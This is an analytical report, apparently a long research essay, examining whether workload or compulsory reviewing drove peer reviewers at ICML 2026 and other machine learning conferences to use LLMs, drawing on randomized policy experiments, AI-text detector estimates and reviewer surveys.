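The policy made practically no difference to decisions, scores or average confidence, and the small gaps are well within what chance would produce. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The table gives quality ratings in standard deviations above or below each area chair's own average, so the gap of 0.08 is small. It shrank to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding length.

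Switching a paper also changed the kind of reviewer it got, which weakens this comparison. The switched papers went to a pool that included all the reviewers who had asked for the ban and none who had asked for the permissive policy. Differences between these reviewers could produce a gap in review length or quality even if none of them used an LLM.

The experiment on reviewers avoids that problem. Its participants had said they would accept either policy, and every paper they were due to review allowed the permissive one. The organizers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. For each of the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews.

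Between the two groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote 199 more characters (95% confidence interval 44 to 354). On the 560 papers for which area chairs had rated reviews from both groups, review quality differed by less than 0.01 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10). This result neither confirms nor rules out the small advantage seen in the experiment on papers.

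The organizers randomized permission to use AI, and many people ignored the rule they were given, so the results don't show that AI has no effect on reviews. Interpreting them requires knowing how much the policy changed what reviewers did. Area chairs' ratings are also a limited measure of quality, since a review with LLM text may read better without being more accurate.

### How much AI text a classifier found

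Kim and colleagues estimated this with Pangram, a commercial classifier that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. They took 100 reviews from each of eight combinations of paper policy and reviewer policy, and weighted the results to represent the whole main track. They also took 500 reviews from each of the two randomized reviewer groups.

Pangram labeled 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Among randomized reviewers, the figures were 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% without it. So when reviewers had agreed not to use an LLM, Pangram still labeled about half of their reviews as partly or entirely LLM-written.

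The share of reviews that Pangram labeled as human-written varied with reviewers' preferences as well as with the rules they worked under. Among reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy, the share was 59.0%, so Pangram did not label 41.0% of reviews by people who had chosen to work without AI as fully human-written. The share was 47.4% among those who would have accepted either policy and worked under the ban, and 29.0% among those who had asked for the permissive policy and got it.

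These percentages depend on how Pangram treats text that a human wrote and an LLM improved. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, using conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, before modern LLMs existed. They had LLMs write new reviews of the same papers, expand a human's main points into a full review, or only polish the human text. They then recorded the same Pangram label that Kim and colleagues used.

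Pangram labeled none of the untouched human reviews as AI-generated or mixed, and it recognized at least 97% of the reviews that newer LLMs had written from scratch. It did badly with human reviews that an LLM had polished, labeling 74.7% as human-written and 3.1% as AI-generated, which leaves about 22% as mixed. When an LLM had expanded a human's points, Pangram labeled 92.6% of the resulting reviews as AI-generated, although the opinions had come from a person.

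The conservative policy banned all LLM use, including polishing, so Pangram misses some violations. It would usually label a review as human-written if the reviewer wrote it in full and then asked an LLM to tidy the English. The true share of reviews that broke the ban could therefore be higher than the 48% that Pangram did not label as human-written.

Grammar checkers could instead make the estimate too high, since the ban made an exception for inadvertent AI use through such tools. Saha and colleagues ran 100 human reviews through Grammarly and accepted every change it suggested. Pangram labeled 89 of the results as human-written and 11 as mixed. If every honest reviewer at ICML had done the same, Pangram would have labeled about 11% of the honest reviews as mixed, and forbidden AI use would still have to account for about 41% of all reviews of conservative-policy papers to bring the total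 up to 48%.

A bigger uncertainty is that Saha and colleagues' human reviews are old. If researchers have since picked up vocabulary and sentence patterns from the LLMs they use every day, Pangram may misclassify their unaided writing more often than it did reviews from 2017. Pangram's developers report a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for human text in general, but they have an interest in reporting a low rate. Pangram may also have been trained on some of the test reviews, which were public. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it look more accurate than it is.

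Still, such errors can hardly explain the gap between the two methods. The hidden-phrase check matched 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, and Pangram found signs of AI in about 30 times as many. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of conservative-policy reviewers admitted using an LLM, which also puts the true rate far above what the check caught. The 506 flagged reviewers are therefore a small and unusual part of those who broke the rule. Findings about them, including how many were reciprocal reviewers, may not apply to someone who wrote a review and had an LLM polish it.

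### How much difference the ban made

Among the randomized reviewers, 64.6% of reviews under the permissive policy were not classified as human-written, compared with 51.8% under the ban. Because these reviewers were assigned to a policy at random, the ban must have caused most of this difference, apart from sampling error. It reduced the share of reviews with recognizable AI text by about a fifth.

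The ban's effect on total AI use could be larger or smaller than the measured effect, because Pangram mostly can't detect polishing, which only the permissive policy allowed. If reviewers under the ban stopped using LLMs to polish their reviews, the classifier missed much of the drop in AI use. If they instead switched from having an LLM write passages to having it polish them, they still broke the ban, but Pangram more often classified their text as human-written.

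This evidence supports the explanation by habit. These reviewers had said they could work under either policy, so they weren't people who insisted on using AI. Yet most of their reviews contained recognizable AI text when the rules allowed some help, and the ban removed only a fraction of it. We would expect this if many researchers now routinely write with an LLM and find it hard to stop for a few weeks. But people who were short of time would also have used LLMs under both policies, and Pangram can't distinguish their use from habitual use.

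The ban changed behavior only modestly, which also limits what the experiment can show about how AI affects reviews. The ban changed Pangram's label for about 13 reviews in every 100. If it affected scores only in those reviews, the average difference between the groups is about one-eighth of the effect on them. In the comparison of randomized reviewers, the confidence interval for scores extends about 0.07 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with an effect of half a point in the reviews that changed. Half a point can matter on a scale where 3 means weak reject and 4 means weak accept. The experiment on papers gives a narrower range for the average score because the organizers switched so many papers, but its two groups also had different kinds of reviewers.

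### An experiment on load or duty

None of this measures whether reviewers used AI because they had too much to do or because they were required to review. The organizers randomized only the AI policy. Reciprocal and invited reviewers could be assigned to either group, with the same target load. If a load of five papers pushed people toward LLMs, it did so with and without the ban, so comparing the groups cancels out that effect.

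The randomized reviewers may also have had fewer papers to review than most. They took part only if every paper they were due to review allowed the permissive policy, and a reviewer with two papers is more likely to meet that condition than one with six. Kim and colleagues warn that these reviewers may differ from the rest in field and seniority.

To measure the effect of load, ICML would have to randomize the number of papers per reviewer. It could give three papers to some reviewers and six to others under the same policy, then compare the share of reviews with AI text. That share should be larger among reviewers with six papers if overwork matters, and about the same in both groups if habit explains nearly everything.

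Such a trial would be feasible. With Pangram's rate near 50%, about 1,600 reviews from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. About 530 reviewers with three papers each and 270 with six could write them, though the trial would need somewhat more because reviews by the same person tend to resemble each other. The conference would get about 1,600 fewer reviews than if everyone had six papers, a loss of less than 2% of the main-track total.

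The effect of the duty to review is harder to test, because people who don't have to review may not write any reviews to compare. The organizers could offer a random group of reciprocal reviewers the chance to withdraw after seeing their assigned papers, with no penalty for their own submissions. They would compare this group's reviews with those from reciprocal reviewers who didn't get the offer. If AI text were rarer in the group that could withdraw, either the most reluctant reviewers had left or those who stayed were more willing to do the work. To tell these apart, the organizers could also look at how many people withdrew and whether they gave lack of time as the reason. They would have to replace everyone who withdrew, so they could only try this on a small scale.

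ICML could make a less conclusive comparison without a new experiment. It knows which reviewers it invited, which ones their co-authors named, how many papers each had, and which reviews contained the hidden phrases. It could compare the share of flagged reviews among invited and reciprocal reviewers who worked under the conservative policy, had the same number of papers and had similar experience. People who were invited first and named later would need a separate category. Because the hidden phrases detect so little of the AI use, the organizers should repeat the calculation with Pangram's labels on a larger sample. Invited reviewers might still differ from the others in unrecorded ways, such as how much they enjoy reviewing. But if the two groups had the same rates, it would be hard to argue that the duty to review was a major cause of the AI use.

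## Surveys: what reviewers said about workload and AI

ICML's organizers have surveyed reviewers about AI three times. They ran two small surveys in November 2025, while the program chairs were designing the LLM policies, and a larger one in July 2026, after the chairs had decided on every paper. In July, reviewers who admitted to questionable AI use commonly blamed their workload. The organizers didn't ask reviewers how many papers they had reviewed or whether they were required to review, so the surveys offer some evidence about overwork but very little about required reviewing. ICML also has not compared the reviewers it invited with those nominated by their co-authors.

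### What reviewers expected in November 2025

Agarwal and colleagues sent the first survey to 1,100 randomly chosen ICML 2025 reviewers, and 150 replied. Both proposed policies allowed some LLM use, but only one let reviewers give the submission to an LLM. Several people asked why the chairs weren't considering a complete ban. The chairs then surveyed another 500 reviewers about policies close to the final ones, and 74 replied.

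In this second survey, about 40% of respondents said that as reviewers they strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have required the ban for their own papers. With 74 replies, each figure could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

When reviewers chose a policy for their actual assignments, only 16.2% preferred the conservative one, compared with 40% in the survey. Authors required it for only 29.4% of main-track papers. Sampling error can't explain the drop among reviewers. People with strong objections to LLMs may have been more eager to answer the survey, or some of them may have decided later that they could accept either policy. The reviewer pool had also grown and changed since 2025.

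In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht ridiculed the chairs for basing a policy on a survey with a 15% response rate. His criticism has some merit, because the survey results differed from the real choices. Still, the case for offering two policies doesn't depend on the exact percentages, and the real preferences were divided too.

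The chairs also asked in both surveys what people were likely to use LLMs for. About 70% said they were likely or very likely to use one to polish their own text. The next most common uses were explaining concepts and searching for related work, followed by summarizing papers. The chairs based the permissive policy on the first three uses and left out summaries because they wanted reviewers to assess the papers themselves.

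About 40% of respondents indicated that a ban on LLM help with writing would hamper them and might make them opt out of reviewing. The chairs' summary combines being hampered with opting out, so it's unclear how many would have opted out. The chairs concluded that a uniform ban was probably the wrong way to engage "the community of volunteer reviewers", but ICML had required a reviewer from most submissions in 2025, so many of the people they surveyed were not volunteers in the ordinary sense.

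Invited reviewers who dislike the rules can decline the next invitation, but ICML gave reciprocal reviewers almost no way out once authors had submitted their papers. Under a uniform ban on AI, some of the 40% would therefore have stayed in the pool and had to either write reviews without it or break the rule. The two-policy system let most of them avoid that choice, unless a co-author had required the conservative policy for their joint paper.

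The chairs also asked how people who preferred the permissive policy would behave if ICML made them follow the ban. They interpreted the answers as suggesting "non-negligible, but not rampant" noncompliance, and warned that people answering a hypothetical question may want to look more honest than they are. ICML never imposed the ban on people who preferred the permissive policy. But most of the people it did put under the ban had accepted it in advance, and more than a fifth of those who answered in July still admitted breaking it.

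### What reviewers admitted in July 2026

The July survey was part of the study by Kim and colleagues. The program chairs sent it to everyone who had submitted at least one review and to the area chairs and senior area chairs. It was open from 5 to 19 July, more than two months after authors had received their decisions. Participants were anonymous and unpaid, and their median completion time was about nine minutes. Of the 1,486 people who replied, 1,311 had been reviewers, about 7% of the reviewer pool.

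Reviewers first said whether they had used an LLM at any point in the process. Those who had used one described how they used it, how carefully they checked its output, and how it affected their time, effort and review quality. The others explained why they hadn't.

Half of the reviewers (662, or 50.5%) had used an LLM. Among the 732 who reported working under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) had used one despite the ban. Among the 425 under the permissive policy, 389 (91.5%) had used one, and 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

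| Use of an LLM | Status under the permissive policy | Permissive-policy reviewers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Checking technical correctness | Not addressed | 40.7% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not addressed | 22.8% |
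| Understanding or answering the authors' reply | Not addressed | 15.3% |
| Combining views from several reviews | Not addressed | 4.5% |

Among all reviewers who had used an LLM, the most common uses were polishing their own text (73.8%), understanding the paper (66.5%) and reviewing related work (37.5%). The permissive policy allowed all three, but each was a violation under the conservative policy, so the 22.5% includes both people who had an LLM fix their grammar and people who had it write the review.

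The 36.5% is probably too low. Kim and colleagues gave reviewers a list of uses to tick, and the list had no entry for asking an LLM to summarize the paper, which the permissive policy prohibited. Someone who had done so would probably have ticked "understanding the paper", which counted as allowed. The figure also leaves out people who used an LLM that trains on what users type, because it wasn't possible to tell from a tool's name whether it met ICML's privacy condition.

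Missing answers affect the results more for the conservative policy, which banned LLM use. Another 154 reviewers either couldn't remember their policy or skipped the question, and 108 of them (70%) said they had used an LLM. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten their policy after two months and that others may have been reluctant to say. If all 154 had been under the ban, the rate of admitted violations would have been 31%.

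Kim and colleagues also excluded reviewers whom the chairs had caught using an LLM under the ban. If all 506 flagged reviewers had been eligible, had replied as often as everyone else and had all admitted it, the rate would have been about 26%. Excluding them therefore doesn't change the rate much, but it does affect the reasons people gave. The hidden phrases mostly caught reviewers who had pasted in an LLM's answer. These reviewers are the most likely to have seen reviewing as a chore, but nobody asked them why they did it.

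Good reviewers were also more likely to reply. ICML gave a Gold award to the top 25% of its reviewers, and this group made up 41.0% of those who answered the question about awards. When Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, the rates barely changed. They were 23.3% under the conservative policy and 35.9% under the permissive one. Reweighting can't correct for differences within each group, though. Among reviewers without an award, those who spent ten minutes on an unpaid survey about peer review were probably more conscientious than those who ignored it.

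The 22.5% is therefore best treated as a minimum, as the classifier's much higher estimate also suggests. Even 22.5% would mean that about 2,500 reviewers broke the ban.

### How many blamed their workload

The evidence on motives comes mostly from one open question. Kim and colleagues asked people whether any of their own LLM use "during this or other review cycles may have been inappropriate", and 527 reviewers who had used an LLM answered. Among those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use, common reasons were too many reviews, too little time, and uncertainty about the limits of acceptable help. Some felt overwhelmed and relied on the LLM more than they had intended.

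Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of people who acknowledged a problem, or how many of them mentioned workload. The omission is frustrating because Kim and colleagues do give percentages for the reasons of people who had not used an LLM. Their summary, that workload pressures and uncertainty often drove noncompliance, could rest on a few dozen answers or a few hundred.

The wording is also a problem. The question was whether people had done something inappropriate, so reasons came only from those who chose to add them. It also covered other review cycles, so someone complaining of overload could have meant a different conference. Only 165 reviewers admitted using an LLM under the conservative policy, which banned it, so at least 362 of the 527 answers came from people who had worked under the permissive policy or hadn't named one.

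This matters especially for the reviewers who said they were uncertain. Their uncertainty was reasonable under the permissive policy. A reviewer could ask an LLM to explain a proof but not to find the paper's weaknesses, and ICML hadn't specified whether asking it to check the proof was allowed. ICML's *LLM Policy* left much less room for doubt for reviewers under the ban, since it excused only inadvertent use. These reviewers might have been unsure whether reading an AI answer at the top of a search page was allowed, but they were unlikely to be unsure about opening ChatGPT.

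Some reviewers' comments about workload may describe other reviewers rather than themselves. When Kim and colleagues asked how to help reviewers write good reviews, many replied that conferences should assign fewer papers. One, guessing about other reviewers, wrote that feeling overwhelmed by the load "is probably what drives many reviewers to LLMs in the first place". Kim and colleagues quote the same phrase, "being overwhelmed by review load", when they describe why people had overused LLMs themselves. Two people may have used the same words, but if both quotations come from one answer, the second is weaker evidence that workload led people to overuse LLMs.

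Reviewers may also find it less embarrassing to admit, even to themselves, that they were too busy than that they didn't care about the authors. Anonymity helps, but a survey like this probably still overstates overwork and understates indifference.

Some evidence about time pressure doesn't rely on self-reports. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of machine learning conferences in which AI-assisted reviews were more common close to the deadline and among reviewers with low confidence. Reviewers who were short of time would produce that pattern, but so would reviewers who put off a job they never wanted. The low confidence would also fit reviewers working outside their field.

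Commentators have been more certain about the cause. Jessica, in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, argues that reviewers don't live up to their good intentions when conferences give them too many papers, and takes ICML's rejections as proof. She adds that many machine learning reviewers are inexperienced and have no choice about reviewing. Her example is an ICLR 2027 reviewer who told a paper's authors that an AI tool had done the review "since I do not have enough time". This reviewer clearly turned to AI for lack of time, but the example is one review from a different conference, which she knew from a screenshot on social media. The 506 reviewers whom ICML flagged had the same target load as thousands whom it didn't flag, so the rejections alone can't show that load was the cause.

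### The missing questions about duty and load

The appendix contains the full questionnaire. Kim and colleagues asked people about their role, policy, awards, career stage, previous reviewing and experience of working in English. They didn't ask how many papers people had reviewed, whether a submission had named them as its reciprocal reviewer, or whether they would have reviewed if they could have refused, so they couldn't compare AI use between people with heavy and light loads, or between required and invited reviewers.

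The existing survey answers allow a rough comparison between reviewers who were required to review and those who weren't. Not all of the 71.7% of reviewers who ticked "author" were required to review, but the 371 who didn't tick it should include hardly any reciprocal reviewers. If the requirement has a large effect, those 371 should have admitted to fewer violations than the reviewers who ticked "author".

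Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison. Only about 200 of the 371 are likely to have named the conservative policy, so the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between the two groups but could easily miss a gap of three or four.

The answers could also help assess the theory that required reviewing brings in inexperienced people who need an LLM's help. More than a third of those who gave their position were PhD students, and the most common amount of reviewing experience was two or three cycles at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR. Kim and colleagues found little difference by career stage or experience in how LLM users checked its output or what effects they noticed. They don't report the shares of junior and senior reviewers who broke the ban, which are needed to test the theory.

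The closest remark to reluctance in the answers was that better rewards would make reviewing feel less "like an unpaid tax on doing research". Kim and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey of 307 reviewers in human-computer interaction, whose main motives were encouraging good research, giving back to the community and finding out about new work. Reviewing was largely voluntary then, and it is still unknown whether reviewers nominated by their co-authors have the same motives.

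### Other reasons to use an LLM

Many reviewers who used LLMs thought their reviews got better, which may have been why they used them. Of those who had used one, 76.2% reported that it had improved their reviews and 57.2% that it had made them more confident in their judgments. Similarly, 76.3% reported saving time and 66.6% reported less effort. At least half of the users must therefore have reported both better reviews and saved time, so it would be a mistake to divide users into careful reviewers and hurried ones.

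Saved time is weak evidence of overwork, because reviewers with time to spare also like to finish early. These questions were also about the effects of using an LLM, which may differ from the reasons for starting to use one. Reviewing with an LLM took longer for 12.5% of users. Some of them may have been checking the LLM's claims or using it to look into things they would otherwise have skipped.

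In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a Gold reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy describes doing the latter. The reviewer used an LLM to check whether a paper's results were comparable with the earlier results it cited, which meant tracing numbers through appendices and other papers. The reviewer used to skim this work when tired, and the LLM helped uncover several unfair comparisons. The reviewer doesn't complain about having too many papers, and liked using the LLM because it made a more thorough job possible.

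The same reviewer also received a review that looked machine-written. It listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, and gave the lowest possible score. The reviewer had no proof that an LLM wrote it, but concluded that LLMs amplify a reviewer's existing attitude, making careful reviewers somewhat better and careless or hostile ones much worse. If that is right, the average effect of required reviewing on AI use matters less than which reviewers it brings in. A conference could have a lot of harmless AI use by willing reviewers and a small amount of very damaging use by unwilling ones.

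Reviewers' own opinions of the improvement may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them, and an earlier study of computer science reviewing that found no link between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey of 120 software engineering reviewers, 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high in quality, but only 29 rated the reviews they received that highly.

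The same caution applies to the signs that LLM users took reviewing seriously. At ICML, 83.7% of them reported checking the output very or extremely carefully. More of them felt that the LLM had made them more engaged in reviewing (38.2%) than less engaged (9.1%), which would be unexpected if they had mainly been trying to avoid the work. But about one in six would have hesitated to stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

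Needing help with English is another plausible reason for using LLMs. A third of the people who answered the question had spent less than three years at an institution that worked mainly in English, and polishing text was the most common use of LLMs. Reviewers who write slowly in English need more time for the same five reviews, so difficulty with the language can add to their workload. Kim and colleagues don't report whether reviewers with less experience of working in English used LLMs more often. Language is also unlikely to explain why a quarter of permissive-policy reviewers asked an LLM for ideas about what to criticize.

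Nobody asked how much people used LLMs in the rest of their work, which would have been the most direct test of whether LLM use was a habit. The November surveys give some evidence. Before they had any ICML 2026 papers to review, most respondents already expected to polish their reviews with an LLM. They may have expected a heavy load, but it seems more likely that they were describing how they normally write.

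Area chairs provide another comparison, because they had agreed to take on a senior role and the duty to review doesn't apply to them. Of the 160 who replied, 75 (46.9%) had used an LLM in that role, close to the 50.5% among reviewers. They mostly used it to polish text and combine the views of several reviewers. According to Kim and colleagues, area chairs received no specific guidance on LLMs, although ICML's written instructions forbade them to use generative AI. People evidently use LLMs for peer review even when they aren't required to take part. Overwork remains a possible cause, however, because area chairs were very busy, with about 14 papers each.

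### Reviewers who did without

Among reviewers who reported the conservative policy, 77.5% said they had used no LLM. ICML had set them the same target load as everyone else, though some may have had fewer papers in practice or more free time. Even so, a load of five or six papers can't be enough on its own to make people break the ban on LLMs.

Of the 649 reviewers who had not used an LLM, 609 gave one or more reasons. Most (61.7%) cited the policy, while 22.2% wanted to keep their own judgment and take responsibility for the review, and 21.5% didn't trust LLMs to do the work well. Fewer had no need of an LLM (12.2%) or thought on principle that reviewing should be left to humans (11.8%). One reviewer thought it only fair to read other people's papers as carefully as they would want others to read theirs. Conferences appeal to the same sense of reciprocity when they require authors to review.

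The ban seems to have held back many people who had no strong objection to LLMs. At least 567 of the 649 non-users were under the ban, while only 36 of the 425 permissive-policy reviewers went without an LLM. Much of this contrast comes from people choosing the policy that suited them, and some from people under the ban not reporting their LLM use. But 61.7% of non-users gave the policy as a reason, so a good many of them would presumably have used an LLM if ICML had allowed it. They had roughly the same workload as the people who broke the ban, so the difference between the two groups must lie partly in how seriously they took the rule, how much time they had, or how likely they thought they were to get caught.

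In software engineering, too, some reviewers with heavy loads don't use AI. Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 reviewers, recruited through personal contacts, social media and the program committees of three conferences. Two thirds (80) called their reviewing load high or very high, and the average was between 25 and 32 reviews a year. When asked what most often kept them from writing better reviews, 110 named their workload and competing priorities. Yet 70 of the 120 used no LLM for reviewing. Even if those 70 included all 40 reviewers with lighter loads, at least 30 of those with high loads used none.

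Reviewers who used an LLM mostly had it improve the presentation of their reviews (39 people) or make them more polite (22). Eleven had it summarize papers, and one had it write a full draft to revise. These figures are self-reported, and Bogner and Verdecchia suspect that actual use was more frequent and more questionable.

These reviewers differ from ICML's in ways that could affect AI use more than workload does. Two thirds held tenured posts and only four were PhD students, while PhD students were the largest group in ICML's survey. Most also worked under publishers' and conferences' rules against giving papers to public LLMs. They could also refuse to review, because conferences and journals invite them, and many had turned down several journal requests in the past year. They complained about overwork at least as strongly as ICML's reviewers did, but most reported reviewing without AI.

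## Other conferences that require authors to review

We know when several other conferences began requiring authors to review, and one sharply increased its requirement in mid-2026. Journals still rely on reviewers who can decline. If required reviewing or a heavy workload leads reviewers to use AI, they should use it more where the requirement or workload is heavier, and their use should jump when organizers increase either.

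### ICLR 2026

ICLR kept its 2025 reviewing requirement for the 2026 conference. According to ICLR's author guide, every submission needed an author registered to review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six. One accepted paper at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal was enough to qualify as a reviewer, whereas ICML required two. Authors with three or more submissions could have them all rejected if they hadn't finished their reviews before the discussion with authors began.

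In practice, ICLR added only some of the registered authors to its reviewer pool and told the rest that their papers were not at risk as a result. It also excused people with many submissions if their invitation to review had expired.

ICLR's reviewers wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each, one fewer than at ICML 2026, but they had less time. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which draws on a news article in *Nature*, reports that reviewers were assigned five papers in two weeks. At the average of 4.2, a reviewer had to finish one about every three days, compared with every five days at ICML. Which conference has the heavier load therefore depends on whether one counts papers or papers per week.

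In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that Pangram's detector had classified 15,899 of the ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and had found some AI involvement, including light editing, in more than half. As a check, Emi ran the same model on ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT's release. It classified none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. Pangram sells the detector, but errors on ordinary human writing are very unlikely to explain thousands of flagged reviews.

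"Fully AI-generated" describes a review's text, and the opinions may still be the reviewer's own. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram usually applies this label when an LLM has expanded a human's points, though Emi used a newer Pangram model, which may behave differently. Emi also argues that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment, because reviews with more AI text had higher scores (about 4.4 against 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today). However, the reviewers who used LLMs may already have been more lenient.

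Plagiarism Today considers the workload a likely cause and notes that authors used AI much less in their papers than in their reviews. Only 9% of submissions were more than half AI text. People want to write their papers and can set their own schedule, while the reviews were compulsory and had a tight deadline. The difference is some evidence that workload matters, but reluctance to review would explain it as well as lack of time. Authors also have much more to lose from a badly written paper than from a badly written anonymous review.

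ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICML's rules were stricter, but a similar share of its reviews showed signs of AI. Weighting Kim and colleagues' Pangram figures by the number of papers under each policy gives about 57% for ICML's main track. The two conferences differed in load, time and rules, so the similar shares may reflect a habit common to their reviewers, or the effects of those differences may have canceled out.

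ICML punished reviewers for breaking its ban on AI use, while ICLR's penalties were for poor reviews. ICLR's chairs announced in November 2025 that people who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could lose their own submissions. The chairs used detectors only to decide which reviews needed a closer look. According to ICLR's retrospective, they ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs then considered this when judging the review's quality. ICLR will drop reviewers from future pools if area chairs repeatedly flagged them for low quality. The retrospective doesn't report how many reviews both detectors flagged, or whether any reviewer lost a paper. An ICLR reviewer who submitted a competent AI-written review without disclosing it therefore ran much less risk of punishment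 than an ICML reviewer who did so under the ban.

### Before and after the duty began

A better test is to follow the same conference as it introduces required reviewing, using the same detector throughout. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on public reviews from three conferences and five journal sources. Gusev set each detector's threshold to flag only 0.1% of 110,080 reviews from before 2023.

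| Conference | Did authors have to review? | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | No | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | No | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Yes | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICLR 2024 | No | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | Yes | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | Yes | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICML 2025 | Yes | 35.5% | 16.6% |
| ICML 2026 | Yes | 51.5% | 30.2% |

At ICLR, the share of reviews that each detector flagged nearly tripled in the first year that authors had to review. That rise alone is not strong evidence against compulsory reviewing, because LLM use was already spreading quickly. At NeurIPS, the duty made no clear difference to the pace. The share that MELD flagged there tripled from 2023 to 2024, before authors had to review, rising by 7.7 percentage points. It rose by 7.2 points the next year, the first year of the duty. The share that GigaCheck flagged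 rose by 3.1 points and then by 4.0 over the same two years.

Reviewer workload explains these increases in AI use even less well. In the year each conference began requiring authors to review, its reviewer pool grew faster than its submissions. The number of submissions per reviewer fell by about 22% at ICLR and 8% at NeurIPS, so each reviewer probably had fewer papers.

ICML and NeurIPS both began requiring authors to review in 2025, and ICML also banned LLMs completely. Yet MELD flagged nearly twice as large a share of ICML's reviews as of NeurIPS's, which reviewers wrote a few months later. The requirement doesn't easily explain this difference. Selection is also unlikely to explain it, since both samples consist mostly or entirely of accepted papers. Gusev warns against comparing levels between the conferences, partly because they use different review forms.

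ICML's reviewing load probably rose by about a quarter from 2025 to 2026, and both detectors flagged many more of its reviews, as the overwork explanation predicts. But the increase in flagged reviews could also have come from ICML beginning to allow some LLM use in 2026, or from a year of improvements in the models.

The two detectors show different trends at ICLR after 2025. The share of reviews that MELD flagged rose from 17.8% in 2025 to 62.7% in 2027, while GigaCheck's share barely changed, from 15.9% to 16.8%. This may be partly because MELD is more sensitive to polishing. When Gusev had an LLM polish human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. Both flagged at least 99% of the reviews that two recent models wrote from scratch, although GigaCheck caught only about two thirds of those by five other models. So the growth at ICLR could have come largely from people who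 wrote their own reviews and had an LLM improve them.

Gusev's main result suggests that this is not the full explanation. Gusev used an LLM to list the problems raised in each review and match them between reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. If one review raises seven problems and another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is one seventh, or 14%.

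Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Polishing can't explain this, because it raised overlap by only about half a point in Gusev's tests. Many reviewers were probably getting some of their criticisms from LLMs, which tend to raise the same criticisms. Overlap also rose between reviews that MELD didn't flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take points from an LLM and put them in their own words, which no text detector would catch. ICLR also began asking for "critical" weaknesses on its 2027 review form, which may have steered reviewers toward the same few problems.

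The number of ICLR papers with at least three reviews doubled over the same year, from 19,461 to 40,559, so the pressure on reviewers may well have grown too. But reviews per paper in Gusev's samples fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and we can't calculate how many papers each reviewer had without a count of the 2027 reviewers.

Estimates vary even for a single conference. For ICLR 2025, MELD flagged 17.8% of reviews and GigaCheck 15.9%. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) reported 20.0%, using a detector trained on reviews from 2021. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated that 26.7% of the reviews contained more than 15% LLM text. This spread of about 11 points is larger than NeurIPS's increase in the first year of its reviewing duty. A difference of a few points between two conferences therefore means little unless the same detector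 produced both figures.

### ACL Rolling Review in May 2026

Authors' duty to review came under heavy strain at ACL Rolling Review in the May 2026 cycle. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) explains what happened.

| Cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1,415 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
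| May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1,424 | 1.6 | 12.0 |

Submissions rose by 62% in four months, while the number of reviewers rose by 23%. If every paper needed three reviews, the average load would have risen from 3.7 papers to 4.8. A year earlier, the organizers had expected about four.

The organizers chose to lower the bar for qualifying as a reviewer and to assign more reviews to authors with several submissions, instead of giving every qualified author the same number. They acknowledged that this might make the reviews worse. They also admitted that they had told authors too late how much they would have to review. Authors had already submitted their papers by then, because the organizers can work out how many reviewers they have only after checking authors' qualifications, which takes several days after the deadline.

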